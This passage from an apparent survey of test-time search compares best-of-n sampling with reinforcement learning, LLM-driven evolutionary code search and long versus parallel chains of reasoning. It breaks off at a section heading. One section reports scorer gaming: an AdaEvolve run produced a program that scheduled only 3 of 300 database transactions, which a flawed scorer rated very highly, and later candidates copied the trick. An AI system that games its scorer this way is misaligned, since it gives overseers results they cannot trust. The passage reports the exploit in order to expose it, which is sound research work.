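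Some of their other experiments fit the argument that training depends on what the model samples. Drawing 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 slightly improved results at large k, though the starting model still did better. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised pass@k at every k they tested. With distillation, the model doesn't have to find the solutions itself.

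They also checked whether the trained model's solutions resemble the starting model's by measuring the probability the starting model gave each answer on two AIME24 problems. The trained model's answers were about as probable as the starting model's own more probable answers, so training had apparently shifted the model towards answers that were already typical. Two problems are too few to establish this in general.

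### How training can lose rare solutions

Exponential reweighting, which describes ideal reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, can also explain why the curves cross. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) applies it to strategies instead of single answers. The model picks a strategy at random from a set that is the same for every problem. Training multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(τf), where f is the strategy's average success rate over all problems and τ measures the amount of training.

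Suppose there are ten problems. Strategy A always solves nine of them, and strategy B always solves only the tenth. The starting model uses each half the time, so its pass@1 is 50%. With τ = 8.6, training raises the probability of A to 99.9% and pass@1 to 90%. But the success rate on the tenth problem falls from 50% to 0.1%. At k = 4, the starting model already has a higher pass@k than the trained model, 94% compared with 90%.

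Liu proves that such a crossing must occur if each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy solves, and if the problems hardest for the starting model depend entirely on strategies with below-average success rates. Without these conditions, performance on every problem can improve at once if one strategy does at least as well as the others on all of them. Liu also shows that no crossing occurs in this idealised model if each problem has a separate policy, so sharing weights between problems can cause losses as well as transfer skills.

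Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen a model's reach, but this follows from the theory's conditions, which nobody has verified for a real language model. The theory also assumes a fixed list of strategies, which rules out inventing a new one. It does allow a very rare strategy to become common if it works on many problems, which could make a previously hopeless problem solvable in a few attempts.

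Zhou proposes that real training loses rare solutions before it has sampled and reinforced them often enough. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO doesn't reinforce the wrong answers, but updates from easier problems keep changing the shared weights and may erase a rare solution.

Zhou tested this by drawing eight attempts at each problem from the starting model before training on it. If all eight failed, Zhou left out the reward for that problem and only penalised movement away from the starting model. On Omni-MATH test problems, pass@256 was 69.1% for the starting model, 68.3% after ordinary training and 73.0% after training with this change. Pass@1 also improved, from 25.1% to 29.0%.

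These results need independent confirmation. At k = 1 and k = 256, Zhou's figures for the starting model and for one of three ordinary training runs are identical to those of Yue and colleagues. Zhou also reports about 200 lost problems in total but about 650 among problems with rare solutions, and these counts are hard to reconcile.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can also gain accuracy by finishing more of its answers. Tests limit how many tokens (pieces of words) an answer may contain, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, therefore divides each change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is the part due to completing answers within the limit, and reliability is the part due to being right more often once finished. Reach is the trained model's score on problems where the starting model finished eight attempts and got them all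 wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems where the trained model did the same. The subtraction is necessary because eight failures can happen by chance, and a model with a 10% success rate fails eight times in a row 43% of the time.

Yang compared 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights with their starting models. Under limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change, and the starting models closed most of this gap when they had more tokens. Under the limits used in training, the average gain in physics was 1.7 percentage points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. Reach added at most 2.1 points for any model on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

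Yang also examined 144 cases where only the trained model had solved a physics problem. In a batch of 121, the starting model solved 87 with 56 more attempts. Another 22 disappeared when Yang generated the answers again, and 9 differed only in the form of the answer. Three cases remained in this batch and two in the other, so five of the 144 (3.5%) remained in total.

A starting model that fails all eight attempts at a problem might still solve it with more, so this test should overstate reach. That makes the small figure for reach more convincing. The results may not apply to weaker starting models, because all 20 runs began with models that already wrote long chains of reasoning, and the main set of physics problems excluded any that a similar model never solved.

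### A trained model that stayed ahead

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a task unfamiliar to most language models. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn a description of a programming problem into a formal specification, which defines the correct outputs without saying how to compute them. The specifications are written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. To pass, a specification has to compile, give the right verdicts on test cases and be approved by language models acting as judges.

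In one experiment, a 27-billion-weight Qwen model was first trained on 19,492 examples, then trained with reinforcement learning on 8,579 other problems. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate on a single attempt from 18.7% to 65.7% across 300 test problems. With 256 attempts per problem, the final model solved 96.3% of them and its starting model solved 85.7%. The final model had already solved 88.2% with eight attempts, so the starting model would need more than 32 times as many attempts to match that result. Within 256 attempts, the final model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved.

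The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at k = 128 to 10.6 at k = 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve. The starting model gained 5.8 points when k doubled from 32 to 64, 4.3 from 64 to 128, and 2.7 from 128 to 256. If its gains kept shrinking at the latest rate, it would level off at about 90% and never catch up with the trained model.

Partial credit and repair tasks probably helped the training. The reward was 0.1 for a specification that failed to compile, 0.2 for one that compiled but failed the tests, 0.4 for one that passed the tests but was otherwise inadequate, and 1 for a full pass. In 37% of the groups on specification problems, none of the 16 attempts passed. The model would have learned nothing from these groups with a pass-or-fail reward, but in 88% of them partial credit gave better attempts higher scores. In the repair tasks, the model revised failed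 attempts using error messages or the judges' comments.

The model also got better at writing attempts that compile, which every problem requires. The share of attempts that failed to compile fell from 49% in the first 40 updates to 15.5% in the last 40. This resembles the six-step example, because progress on one part of the task raises the success rate on problems the model has never solved.

The result is limited evidence that training let the model solve problems it couldn't solve before. No success in 256 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2%, so the starting model might solve many of the 33 problems with a few thousand attempts. The starting model's coverage also depended on the earlier training on examples, and Wang and colleagues didn't report pass@256 for the original Qwen model. Experts reviewed 100 of the specifications that the tests and judges had accepted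 and found 10 wrong. Such errors could account for some of the 33 problems, but probably not most.

Others claim that reinforcement learning widens reach if training lasts long enough. According to Wang and colleagues, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that prolonged training expanded the set of solvable problems most where the starting model was weak. But Yang studied ProRL v2, a model trained this way, and found that its gain in physics came entirely from finishing within the training limit. Across the models Yang studied, the number of training steps was only weakly correlated with reach (rank correlation 0.13). In Yue and colleagues' run, longer training reduced pass@256, though 450 steps on 2,000 problems is a small test of prolonged training.

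### Lucky guesses at large k

Pass@k can also overstate what the starting model can do, because it counts lucky guesses. Dragoi and colleagues tested models on probability problems that had only about 30 different answers. Guessing uniformly among 30 answers would give a pass@100 of 97%. The starting model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would give 64% at k = 1,024, the largest k that Yue and colleagues used.

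Dragoi and colleagues propose counting the problems that a model solves in at least a threshold share of its attempts. On problems unlike those in training, the starting model solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, and a model trained with GRPO solved 22.7%. With the threshold at four fifths, the figures were 1.1% and 12.0%. They also show that pass@k is a weighted average of this measure over all thresholds, with most of the weight on thresholds near zero when k is large. At k = 256, the weighted average threshold is about 0.4%.

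Guessing doesn't explain all the crossings. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where an answer has to pass many tests, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. The pattern also remained after they removed 12 AIME24 problems that the starting model could sometimes guess without reasoning. They then read the starting model's correct answers to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the problems. On AIME24 they could judge only six such problems, and five had a valid solution.

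Dragoi and colleagues' measure shows that trained models are more reliable, which Yue and colleagues don't dispute. It doesn't show that trained models can solve more problems, because its threshold of a fifth excludes every solution that best-of-n would need more than a few attempts to find.

### Conditions that seem to matter

The most important factor seems to be how often the starting model succeeds, relative to the number of attempts made in training. Training makes frequent solutions reliable, while rare ones may become common or disappear. To learn much rarer solutions, the model needs partial credit, a teacher's solutions or skills learned on other problems. Wang and colleagues' training offered partial credit and a skill that many problems shared, whereas Yue and colleagues' models received no credit for partly correct work and could already solve most of the test problems within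 256 attempts.

This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two studies also differ in their models, tasks and earlier training. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat their experiment with a pass-or-fail reward, which would have shown how much partial credit contributed. Researchers could test skill transfer by training a model on each step separately, then comparing it with the base model on held-back problems that need a new combination of those steps, with k in the tens of thousands. The pass@k comparisons in these studies also cover only models with up to 32 billion weights, so they don't show what much larger models would gain from much longer training.

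## Searching for programs that solve open problems

Nobody knows the best answer to an open research problem, but a computer can often score any proposed answer. A faster piece of code or a tighter mathematical bound is then a discovery even if every other attempt failed, which should suit best-of-n, since it needs only one good sample. But the score is usually a number rather than a pass or fail, so an adaptive search can build on partial success. Several groups have compared best-of-n with evolutionary search or reinforcement learning on such problems, using the same budget for each method.

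### The loop

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It keeps a store of programs with their scores. At each step it picks a good program, shows it to a language model along with the problem description and a few other stored programs, and asks for a better version. It then runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the store. The prompts change as the store improves, but the model's weights stay the same.

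*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system of the same type in detail. When the system refines good programs, it picks a parent with probability inversely proportional to the program's rank, so the best program is twice as likely to be picked as the second best. With 40 stored programs, the best would be picked 23% of the time. The system also shows the model some of the parent's ancestors and a few unrelated programs, so the model can combine ideas from several lines. Separate populations evolve side by side and only occasionally exchange their best programs, which keeps one idea from taking over too early.

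Reusing stored programs shifts the distribution that new candidates come from, as repeated selection did in the Illinois maize. Best-of-n uses the same language model but sends it the same prompt every time, without stored programs.

In mathematics, the program usually searches for the answer when it runs. One standard test, circle packing, is to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A candidate program has several minutes to find good positions and may use hill climbing or gradient descent. A single draw in best-of-n can therefore contain a whole adaptive search. Picking the best of n such programs is like picking the best of n restarts of a search, except that each restart may use a different method.

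In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that fill a grid with as many ones as possible, without putting ones at all nine crossings of any three rows and three columns. Using OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, they determined the exact maximum for three grid sizes, for less than $30 each. They published seven programs that reached the maximum for some grid. Three repeatedly altered and repaired a grid at random, two used repeating patterns, and two did little more than print a finished grid.

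Bhan and colleagues didn't try best-of-n, so their discoveries don't show that the evolutionary loop was necessary. Such comparisons are often missing. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which was compared with random search on an equal budget.

### 25,600 attempts at one problem

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) ran best-of-n with 25,600 samples per problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, draws the same number of samples, but it reuses earlier solutions and trains the model by reinforcement learning on the one problem it is trying to solve. In each of 50 steps, it picks eight stored solutions, makes 64 attempts to improve each one (512 in total), and then updates the model's weights. All the methods used the same open model, gpt-oss-120b, and a run of TTT-Discover cost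 about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, but a discovery depends only on the best attempt. TTT-Discover therefore gives each attempt a weight proportional to e^(βR), where R is its reward, as in exponential reweighting. A larger β concentrates the update on the top attempts, and the method adjusts β for each starting solution. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which later built on TTT-Discover, sets β so that the weights have a KL divergence of one bit from equal weights, the same as if only the better half of the attempts were kept.

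To choose which stored solution s to reuse, TTT-Discover picks the one with the highest value of

Q(s) + c·P(s)·√(1+T)/(1+n(s)).

Q(s) is the best reward reached so far from s, P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher, n(s) counts how often the search has already built on s or its descendants, T is the total number of such expansions, and c is a constant. The second term directs some attempts to good solutions that the search has rarely built on. Researchers call this kind of rule PUCT.

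The table gives the main results. The kernel is a short program for an H100 graphics processor that performs a step in predicting protein structures. The two contests are past programming competitions, and the last row gives scores for methods that remove noise from measurements of gene activity.

| Problem | Better | Best human | Best-of-25,600 | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
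| Kernel, microseconds | lower | 1,371 | 5,390 | not reported | 1,161 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| Fishing-net contest | higher | 566,997 | 554,171 | not reported | 567,062 |
| Production-planning contest, millions | higher | 847.7 | 772.4 | not reported | 848.4 |
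| Gene-activity denoising | higher | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover beat best-of-n on every problem in the table, but the margin varied enormously. The best kernel from best-of-n took 4.6 times as long to run as TTT-Discover's and 3.9 times as long as the best human one.

Best-of-n did much better on Erdős' minimum overlap problem. The problem is to divide the numbers from 1 to 2k into two equal groups so that no difference between members of different groups occurs too often. Mathematicians have proved that the limiting value is above 0.379005, so the human upper bound can fall by at most about 0.5%. AlphaEvolve had lowered the human bound by 3 millionths, to 0.380924. From the same starting point, best-of-n lowered it by 21 millionths and TTT-Discover by 51 millionths.

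Best-of-n beat both OpenEvolve and AlphaEvolve's published bound, but neither comparison is a fair test of evolutionary search. AlphaEvolve used different language models and an unknown budget. OpenEvolve used the same model and number of samples as best-of-n, but its prompts grew so long that many responses were cut off at the length limit.

On the first autocorrelation inequality, a bound on how a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself, best-of-n ended at 1.51004, about as far as TTT-Discover got in its first stage. In that stage, TTT-Discover got down to about 1.510 by trying and improving gradient-based methods. It then reached 1.504 mostly with linear programming, and improved further by concentrating on the constraints closest to being violated.

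### Reuse and learning

To find out which parts of TTT-Discover mattered, Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed some of them and reran it on the kernel problem. Every version drew the same number of samples. They timed these kernels on their own equipment, whereas the H100 times in the previous table come from the competition's leaderboard.

| Learning | Reuse | Best kernel (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
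| None (best-of-n) | None | 5,352 |
| Average reward | None | 5,329 |
| Exponential weights, adjusted β | None | 5,274 |
| None | PUCT | 2,061 |
| Average reward | PUCT | 1,986 |
| Exponential weights, fixed β | PUCT | 1,484 |
| Exponential weights, adjusted β | Usually the best so far | 1,329 |
| Exponential weights, adjusted β | PUCT | 1,203 |

Reuse without learning produced a kernel 2.6 times as fast as best-of-n's. Learning alone made a difference of at most 1.5%, which is too small to mean much, since even the full method's time differs by 3.6% between the two tables. But adding learning to reuse made the kernel 1.7 times as fast as it was with reuse alone. This gain depended on the exponential weights, because ordinary reinforcement learning on the average reward added only 4%.

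Learning probably failed without reuse because every attempt had to turn an unoptimised kernel into an excellent one in a single response. Few or no attempts succeeded, so training had little to reinforce. With reuse, an attempt only has to make one more improvement to a kernel that is already good. The exact rule for choosing what to reuse mattered less. A rule that usually picked the best kernel so far led to a final kernel only 10% slower than the one found with PUCT.

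The experiment covers one problem, with one run of each version, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have helped the reduced versions. They also note that the simpler reuse rule works well when a good kernel happens to turn up early. The gap between 5,300 and 2,000 is probably too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the versions that include reuse could change.

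Feng and colleagues ran a broader test on six mathematical problems, averaging results over three runs. They gave each method a nominal budget of 25,600 attempts and used Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights. TTT-Discover beat best-of-n in all 12 comparisons, and so did SimpleTES, which refines earlier solutions without changing the model's weights. SimpleTES achieved between 83% and 97% of TTT-Discover's improvement over best-of-n with the smaller model, and between 37% and more than 100% with the larger one. Reusing earlier solutions therefore seems to account for most of the gain on these problems too, at least with the smaller model.

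Reuse doesn't always beat best-of-n, though. OpenEvolve did better than best-of-n in nine of the 12 comparisons, and ShinkaEvolve, another evolutionary system, did better in eight. ThetaEvolve, which also combines reuse with reinforcement learning, did worse than best-of-n on four of the six problems with the larger model. Feng and colleagues don't report how much the three runs varied, so some of the narrow wins and losses may be due to chance.

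### Simple methods on a $20 budget

A month after TTT-Discover, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) came to a very different conclusion. It compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method to use on language models from the Gemini 2.5 family.

One simple method was independent sampling, which is best-of-n. The other was sequential. It sampled a batch of 20 programs, picked three at random from those that ran successfully, and showed them to the model with their scores when asking for new programs. After ten batches it started again from scratch. This method reuses earlier results only weakly, because any program that runs without errors can enter a later prompt, however poor its score.

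Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the sequential method did so on six. On two of independent sampling's four, all three methods reached exactly the same value. On the other five problems, independent sampling fell short of ShinkaEvolve by 0.03% to 6%.

Independent sampling fell furthest behind on the Heilbronn problem, which is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. It reached 0.0334, compared with 0.0356 for ShinkaEvolve and 0.0365 for the sequential method, which matched AlphaEvolve's result. A little reuse therefore helped on this problem, but ShinkaEvolve, the more elaborate evolutionary system, gained less from it than the sequential method did.

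Independent sampling also finishes sooner, because all the attempts can run at once. Both simple methods took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

Gideoni and colleagues found that hints in the prompt could change the result as much as the search method did. ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert advice on circle packing, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The same advice made both simple methods perform worse, perhaps because its writers had designed it to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. A comparison that gives each system its own prompt therefore also tests the prompts.

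They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the expense, and single runs can mislead. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks. On one task, planning data transfers between cloud providers, EvoX ranked last by average run but first by best of 40. Some systems gained more from restarts than others.

### Changing the search space

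The biggest improvement in Gideoni and colleagues' study came from changing how a problem was formulated. The uncertainty inequality concerns how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform can both stop being negative. The goal is to find a function that gives as low a bound as possible. The usual formulation builds this function from four standard curves, and the search only chooses how much of each to use. Mathematicians had reached a bound of 0.3523 this way. AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the study reached 0.3521.

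Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight curves instead of four and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as searching within the old one had.

Narrowing the search space made the results worse. When no circle's radius could exceed 0.1, all three methods found the same packing, with radii that added up to 2.514 instead of about 2.636. When the function in Erdős' problem could have only ten steps, they all reached 0.3824, which is worse than the bound mathematicians already had.

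They conclude that the search space matters far more than the search algorithm. This is convincing for problems where every method reaches the limit of its search space, since only changing the space can then improve the result. But when methods tie in this way, we can't tell whether they would differ on a problem where the limit is far away. On the kernel problem, every version of TTT-Discover searched the same space of programs, yet the best result was more than four times as fast as the worst.

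In the best-of-n model, a new formulation changes the base distribution, so constructions that previously had zero probability become possible. In these experiments, people chose the formulation, and none of the search methods could change it.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a large difference. In both studies, best-of-n came within a few per cent of the adaptive methods on the problems they have in common. The huge gap in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* is on the kernel task, and the other study has nothing comparable.

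Programs for mathematical problems can do much of the searching themselves. They had five minutes to run in Gideoni and colleagues' study and ten in the other. TTT-Discover's best program for Erdős' problem combined gradient descent, random hill climbing and simulated annealing, a kind of hill climbing that sometimes accepts a worse position to escape a local optimum. A sampled program like this can test a great many constructions before it is scored, so best-of-n benefits from an adaptive search without running one itself. A kernel is scored on its own running time, so it can't spend minutes searching for a better version of itself, and all the improvement has to happen between attempts.

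The first attempts at the kernel also left far more room for improvement than there was on Erdős' problem, where at most half a per cent remained to be gained over the human bound. Experts from the competition explained that TTT-Discover's kernel merged many small operations, stored numbers with less precision and left the large multiplications to an existing library. Each change helps by itself, so a search that builds on earlier improvements can make them one at a time, whereas best-of-n has to get all of them right in one response.

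The starting point may matter for the same reason. In the fishing-net contest, Yuksekgonul and colleagues supplied a starting program that would already have placed fifth, and best-of-n finished 2.3% behind TTT-Discover. In the planning contest they supplied no starting program, and best-of-n finished 9% behind. Two different contests are weak evidence, but we would expect this pattern if a good starting program makes up for a lack of reuse.

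It is harder to judge how much the budget affected the results. A search that accumulates improvements should gain more from 25,600 attempts than from the 500 to 800 steps that ShinkaEvolve could take for $20. That budget seems to have been too small for any method on the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. The best known arrangement in 11 dimensions has 593 spheres, but both simple methods found 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402. Gideoni and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold at larger budgets and cite a study whose experiments cost hundreds of dollars each. But that study compared AlphaEvolve with a simpler form of evolution, so it doesn't show how independent sampling would have done.

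Two later papers support the idea that reuse helps when there is room to improve. In *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026), evolution did no better than fresh sampling on easy versions of bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible. On harder versions, recombining stored programs beat fresh sampling with the same budget in seven of nine comparisons that weren't ties, but modifying a single parent gave no statistically significant advantage. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) suggests that reuse can help even on a small budget if the task suits it. With only 64 attempts per run to write programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity, evolution kept improving throughout, while repeated prompting gained little after the first draws.

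Nobody has tested these explanations separately. An experiment could keep the problem, model and prompt fixed and vary only how long each program may run. If the inner search explains why best-of-n does well in mathematics, best-of-n's disadvantage should grow as the time limit shrinks.

### Counting tokens instead of programs

Most of these comparisons gave each method the same number of attempts, although an attempt that reads old programs requires more computation. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in 600 runs, 40 for each combination of three evolutionary systems and five tasks. The evolutionary systems used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens per new program, including retries and extra calls to the model, while independent sampling used between 4,000 and 6,000. Best-of-n could make about six attempts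 with the tokens an evolutionary system used for one.

With equal tokens, evolution beat best-of-n by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations and was about 1% behind in another. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution won by 23% to 28%. Independent sampling also lost most heavily on this problem in Gideoni and colleagues' study. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* suggests that editing a good program keeps producing improvements for a long time on the Heilbronn problem, whereas on the other four tasks a fresh sample is almost as good.

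The paper says evolution's advantage is often an accounting artefact, but the accounting made little difference in its own figures. On average, evolution scored 1.09 times as high as best-of-n with equal attempts and 1.07 times as high with equal tokens. This is unsurprising, because best-of-n usually gains little from six times as many draws. Evolution's advantage was already small on most of these tasks with equal attempts.

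The chosen budget also favours best-of-n. Oved and colleagues had 8,000 independent samples per task, so they stopped the comparison at the number of tokens those samples had used. By then best-of-n had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, and the last doubling of the number of samples added between 0% and 3.6%. The evolutionary searches were still improving and had used only about a fifth of their recorded runs, so the reported margins would probably be larger with more computation.

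Counting tokens would hardly change the kernel result. Yuksekgonul and colleagues assumed an average prompt of 3,000 tokens and an average response of 16,000, so leaving out the prompt would save best-of-n less than a sixth of the tokens. TTT-Discover needs extra computation to update its weights, but reuse without any updates gave most of the gain.

### Programs that exploit the scorer

Oved and colleagues initially found evolution's largest advantage on a task where programs schedule database transactions. An evolutionary system called AdaEvolve scored 5.06 times as high as best-of-n. When they checked its winning program, they found that it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the scorer had treated this as a very fast schedule. Counting only programs that scheduled every transaction, AdaEvolve scored 1.02 times as high as best-of-n.

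Best-of-n had the same flawed scorer and thousands of attempts, but its best score was only about a fifth as high, so its samples apparently never exploited the flaw as fully. Garrabrant worried about this kind of difference, though the comparison here is at equal budgets, not equal scores. The adaptive searches also varied in how much they exploited the flaw, since all 40 of EvoX's best programs scheduled every transaction.

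*Evolution or Illusion?* reports that only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs reached this extreme exploit, so someone who ran the system once would probably have missed it. Keeping the best of all 40 runs selected it. Once the exploit appeared in a run, evolution spread it, because high-scoring programs are more likely to become parents. In the worst-affected run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used it, as did more than a third of all candidates. Independent samples can't copy an exploit from one another, but best-of-n would still have selected this one if a single sample had found it.

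## One long chain of reasoning or many short ones

An evolutionary system can run and score one program before generating the next. A language model working on a mathematics problem usually gets no score until it has written out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and given an answer. With a fixed number of tokens, a user can generate many independent answers, as in best-of-n, or one long attempt in which later reasoning builds on earlier reasoning.

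Suppose a task has ten steps and the model guesses each one correctly half the time. If the user can check only the final answer, all ten guesses have to be right in the same attempt, which takes 1,024 attempts on average, or 10,240 guesses. If the user can check each step before the model moves on, each step takes two guesses on average and the whole task takes 20. Adding an eleventh step raises the first total to 22,528 guesses and the second to 22.

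### Finding a route through a graph

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied a task with a similar structure. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines. The model receives a list of the lines in random order, a starting point and two targets, and has to identify which target is connected to the start. Exactly one is, so guessing is right half the time.

One of their theorems compares a single long chain with many very short ones. It covers transformers, the standard design for language models, with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. A chain whose length grows as some power of the graph's size can solve every such problem, because it has room to run an ordinary search algorithm. A majority vote among chains with a constant number of tokens does hardly better than chance on some graphs, even when the number of votes also grows as a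 power of the graph's size. This is because a very short chain is equivalent to a shallow circuit, and counting the votes adds only one layer. The proof relies on a common but unproven conjecture that such shallow circuits can't determine whether two points in a graph are connected.

For longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simplified model in which a chain looks up the neighbours of one point at a time, and its length is proportional to the number of look-ups. If the graph is two separate lines of L points, a chain with L−1 look-ups always finds the answer, while one with (L−2)/2 or fewer is right exactly half the time.

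The exponential gap appears on a graph made of d links in series. Each link has a short route of l lines and a long route of 2l lines, with nothing to show in advance which is short. The chain can move only to points next to those it has already looked up. For any δ between 0 and 1, some method using (1+δ)·2ld look-ups succeeds with probability at least 1 − e^(−dδ²/2), but no method using at most (1−δ)·1.5ld look-ups succeeds with probability above 1/2 + e^(−3dδ²/4).

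With d = 1,000 and δ = 0.2, a chain of 2,400·l look-ups fails less than once in 400 million attempts. A chain half as long reaches a target less than once in five trillion attempts, even though it is still longer than the shortest route. Best-of-n would therefore need trillions of the shorter chains to replace one longer chain. This assumes that real chains of thought explore a graph by such look-ups, and Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption has no direct theoretical backing.

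Their experiments support it on a small scale. They trained four-layer transformers on graphs with up to five links and a dead end at each junction. Some models learned from chains that listed only the shortest route, and others from complete records of a depth-first search, which follows one route until it gets stuck and then backs up to try another. On graphs with five links, the models trained on searches always found a valid route, while those trained on shortest routes never did.

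The models trained on shortest routes guessed each turn, from three options at the first junction and four at each later one. Their chance of guessing every turn correctly on a route of d links is 1/(3·4^(d−1)), which is 1 in 48 for three links and 1 in 768 for five. On graphs with three links, best-of-n improved just as this formula predicts for independent guesses. So the best-of-n arithmetic was correct for short chains of reasoning, and it implied that each extra link in the route would require four times as many chains.

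A model can also learn to write longer chains. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a model trained on routes that were direct but not always the shortest, and trained it further on the chains it wrote that reached a target. After four rounds, its success rate on three-link graphs rose from 21% to 92%. Its chains became longer and it backtracked more often, although its original training examples contained no backtracking.

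Three existing language models with 32 billion weights behaved similarly on a small graph. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than chance, and majority voting helped only beyond that point. Mirtaheri and colleagues conclude that once chains are long enough, extra length brings diminishing returns and parallel sampling becomes the better choice. Where that happens is unclear, because they also report that with their small model, longer chains did better than parallel sampling at every total token budget.

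The crossover should depend on how often a single chain succeeds. If it succeeds half the time, a second independent chain raises the chance of at least one success to 75%, so doubling the length of the first chain is better only if it raises that chain's success rate above 75%. Token counts understate the computation used by long chains, since each new token takes more computation when there is more text before it.

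### Revising an answer or starting again

Extra tokens let the model explore new points in the graph task, but after a model has given an answer, they may only repeat the same reasoning. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, using models trained to write long chains of thought: QwQ, LIMO and three smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They used 90 AIME problems. Each time a model finished, they removed its final answer, added "Wait" or "Alternatively" and let it continue, 40 times in all.

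The accuracy of QwQ and the smallest R1 model, with 1.5 billion weights, fell steadily. The other three models improved at first, then fluctuated, and gained nothing more after about ten revisions. In every model, fewer than 10% of revisions turned a wrong answer into a right one. The R1 models with 14 and 32 billion weights kept their original wrong answer in 70% and 72% of cases.

Zeng and colleagues report that, for the same number of generated tokens, independent samples raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, much more than revisions did for QwQ and the 32-billion-weight R1 model. Users also need a way to choose among the samples, and majority voting worked fairly well. Increasing the number of answers from two to 16 raised its accuracy from 59.8% to 72.9% for R1 and from 41.8% to 51.3% for QwQ. A vote between two answers is no better than a single answer,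 so these gains are roughly what voting adds over answering once.

Zeng and colleagues also found that correct solutions were shorter on average than incorrect ones to the same problem. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes errors, because a model may write more after its reasoning has gone wrong.

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause of this gap. It compared up to eight independent answers with up to eight successive ones from Qwen3, R1-derived and Gemini 2.5 models, using the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and 167 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Independent answers did better in both mathematics and programming. In mathematics, simply asking the model to answer again worked better than asking it to find and fix its mistakes.

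One possible cause of the gap was that independent sampling uses a vote or a set of tests to pick the best answer, whereas sequential sampling keeps the last one. When Gu and colleagues selected from the successive answers in the same way, the gap narrowed in programming but didn't close. In mathematics, the gap remained or even grew when they assumed a perfect selector, so the successive answers contained fewer correct solutions to choose from.

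Another possibility was that a long prompt makes the model perform worse. To test this, up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code were put before each programming problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 62.2% without the extra code and 63.2% with the longest prompt, and the best of eight answers was correct 77.8% of the time in both cases.

The best-fitting explanation was that models explored less. They wrote much less new reasoning when they could see earlier answers, and their new answers resembled the old ones. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-14B repeated almost the same flawed argument and the same wrong answer, 147, when the right answer was 735. Gu and colleagues also found attention patterns typical of copying, whether the earlier answers were right or wrong.

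They also drew several answers in parallel from a prompt that already contained earlier ones. A single new answer was more accurate with the earlier answers in the prompt, but when several were drawn, sampling without them did better. Seeing earlier work seems to raise average quality but reduce variety, and by the arithmetic of correlated draws, best-of-n gains less when the samples vary less.

Gu and colleagues compared equal numbers of answers, not equal numbers of tokens. The successive answers contained less reasoning, so their results alone don't show that revision is worse per token. Zeng and colleagues' comparison does show that it is worse per token, but for older models.

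### Keeping the benefit of both

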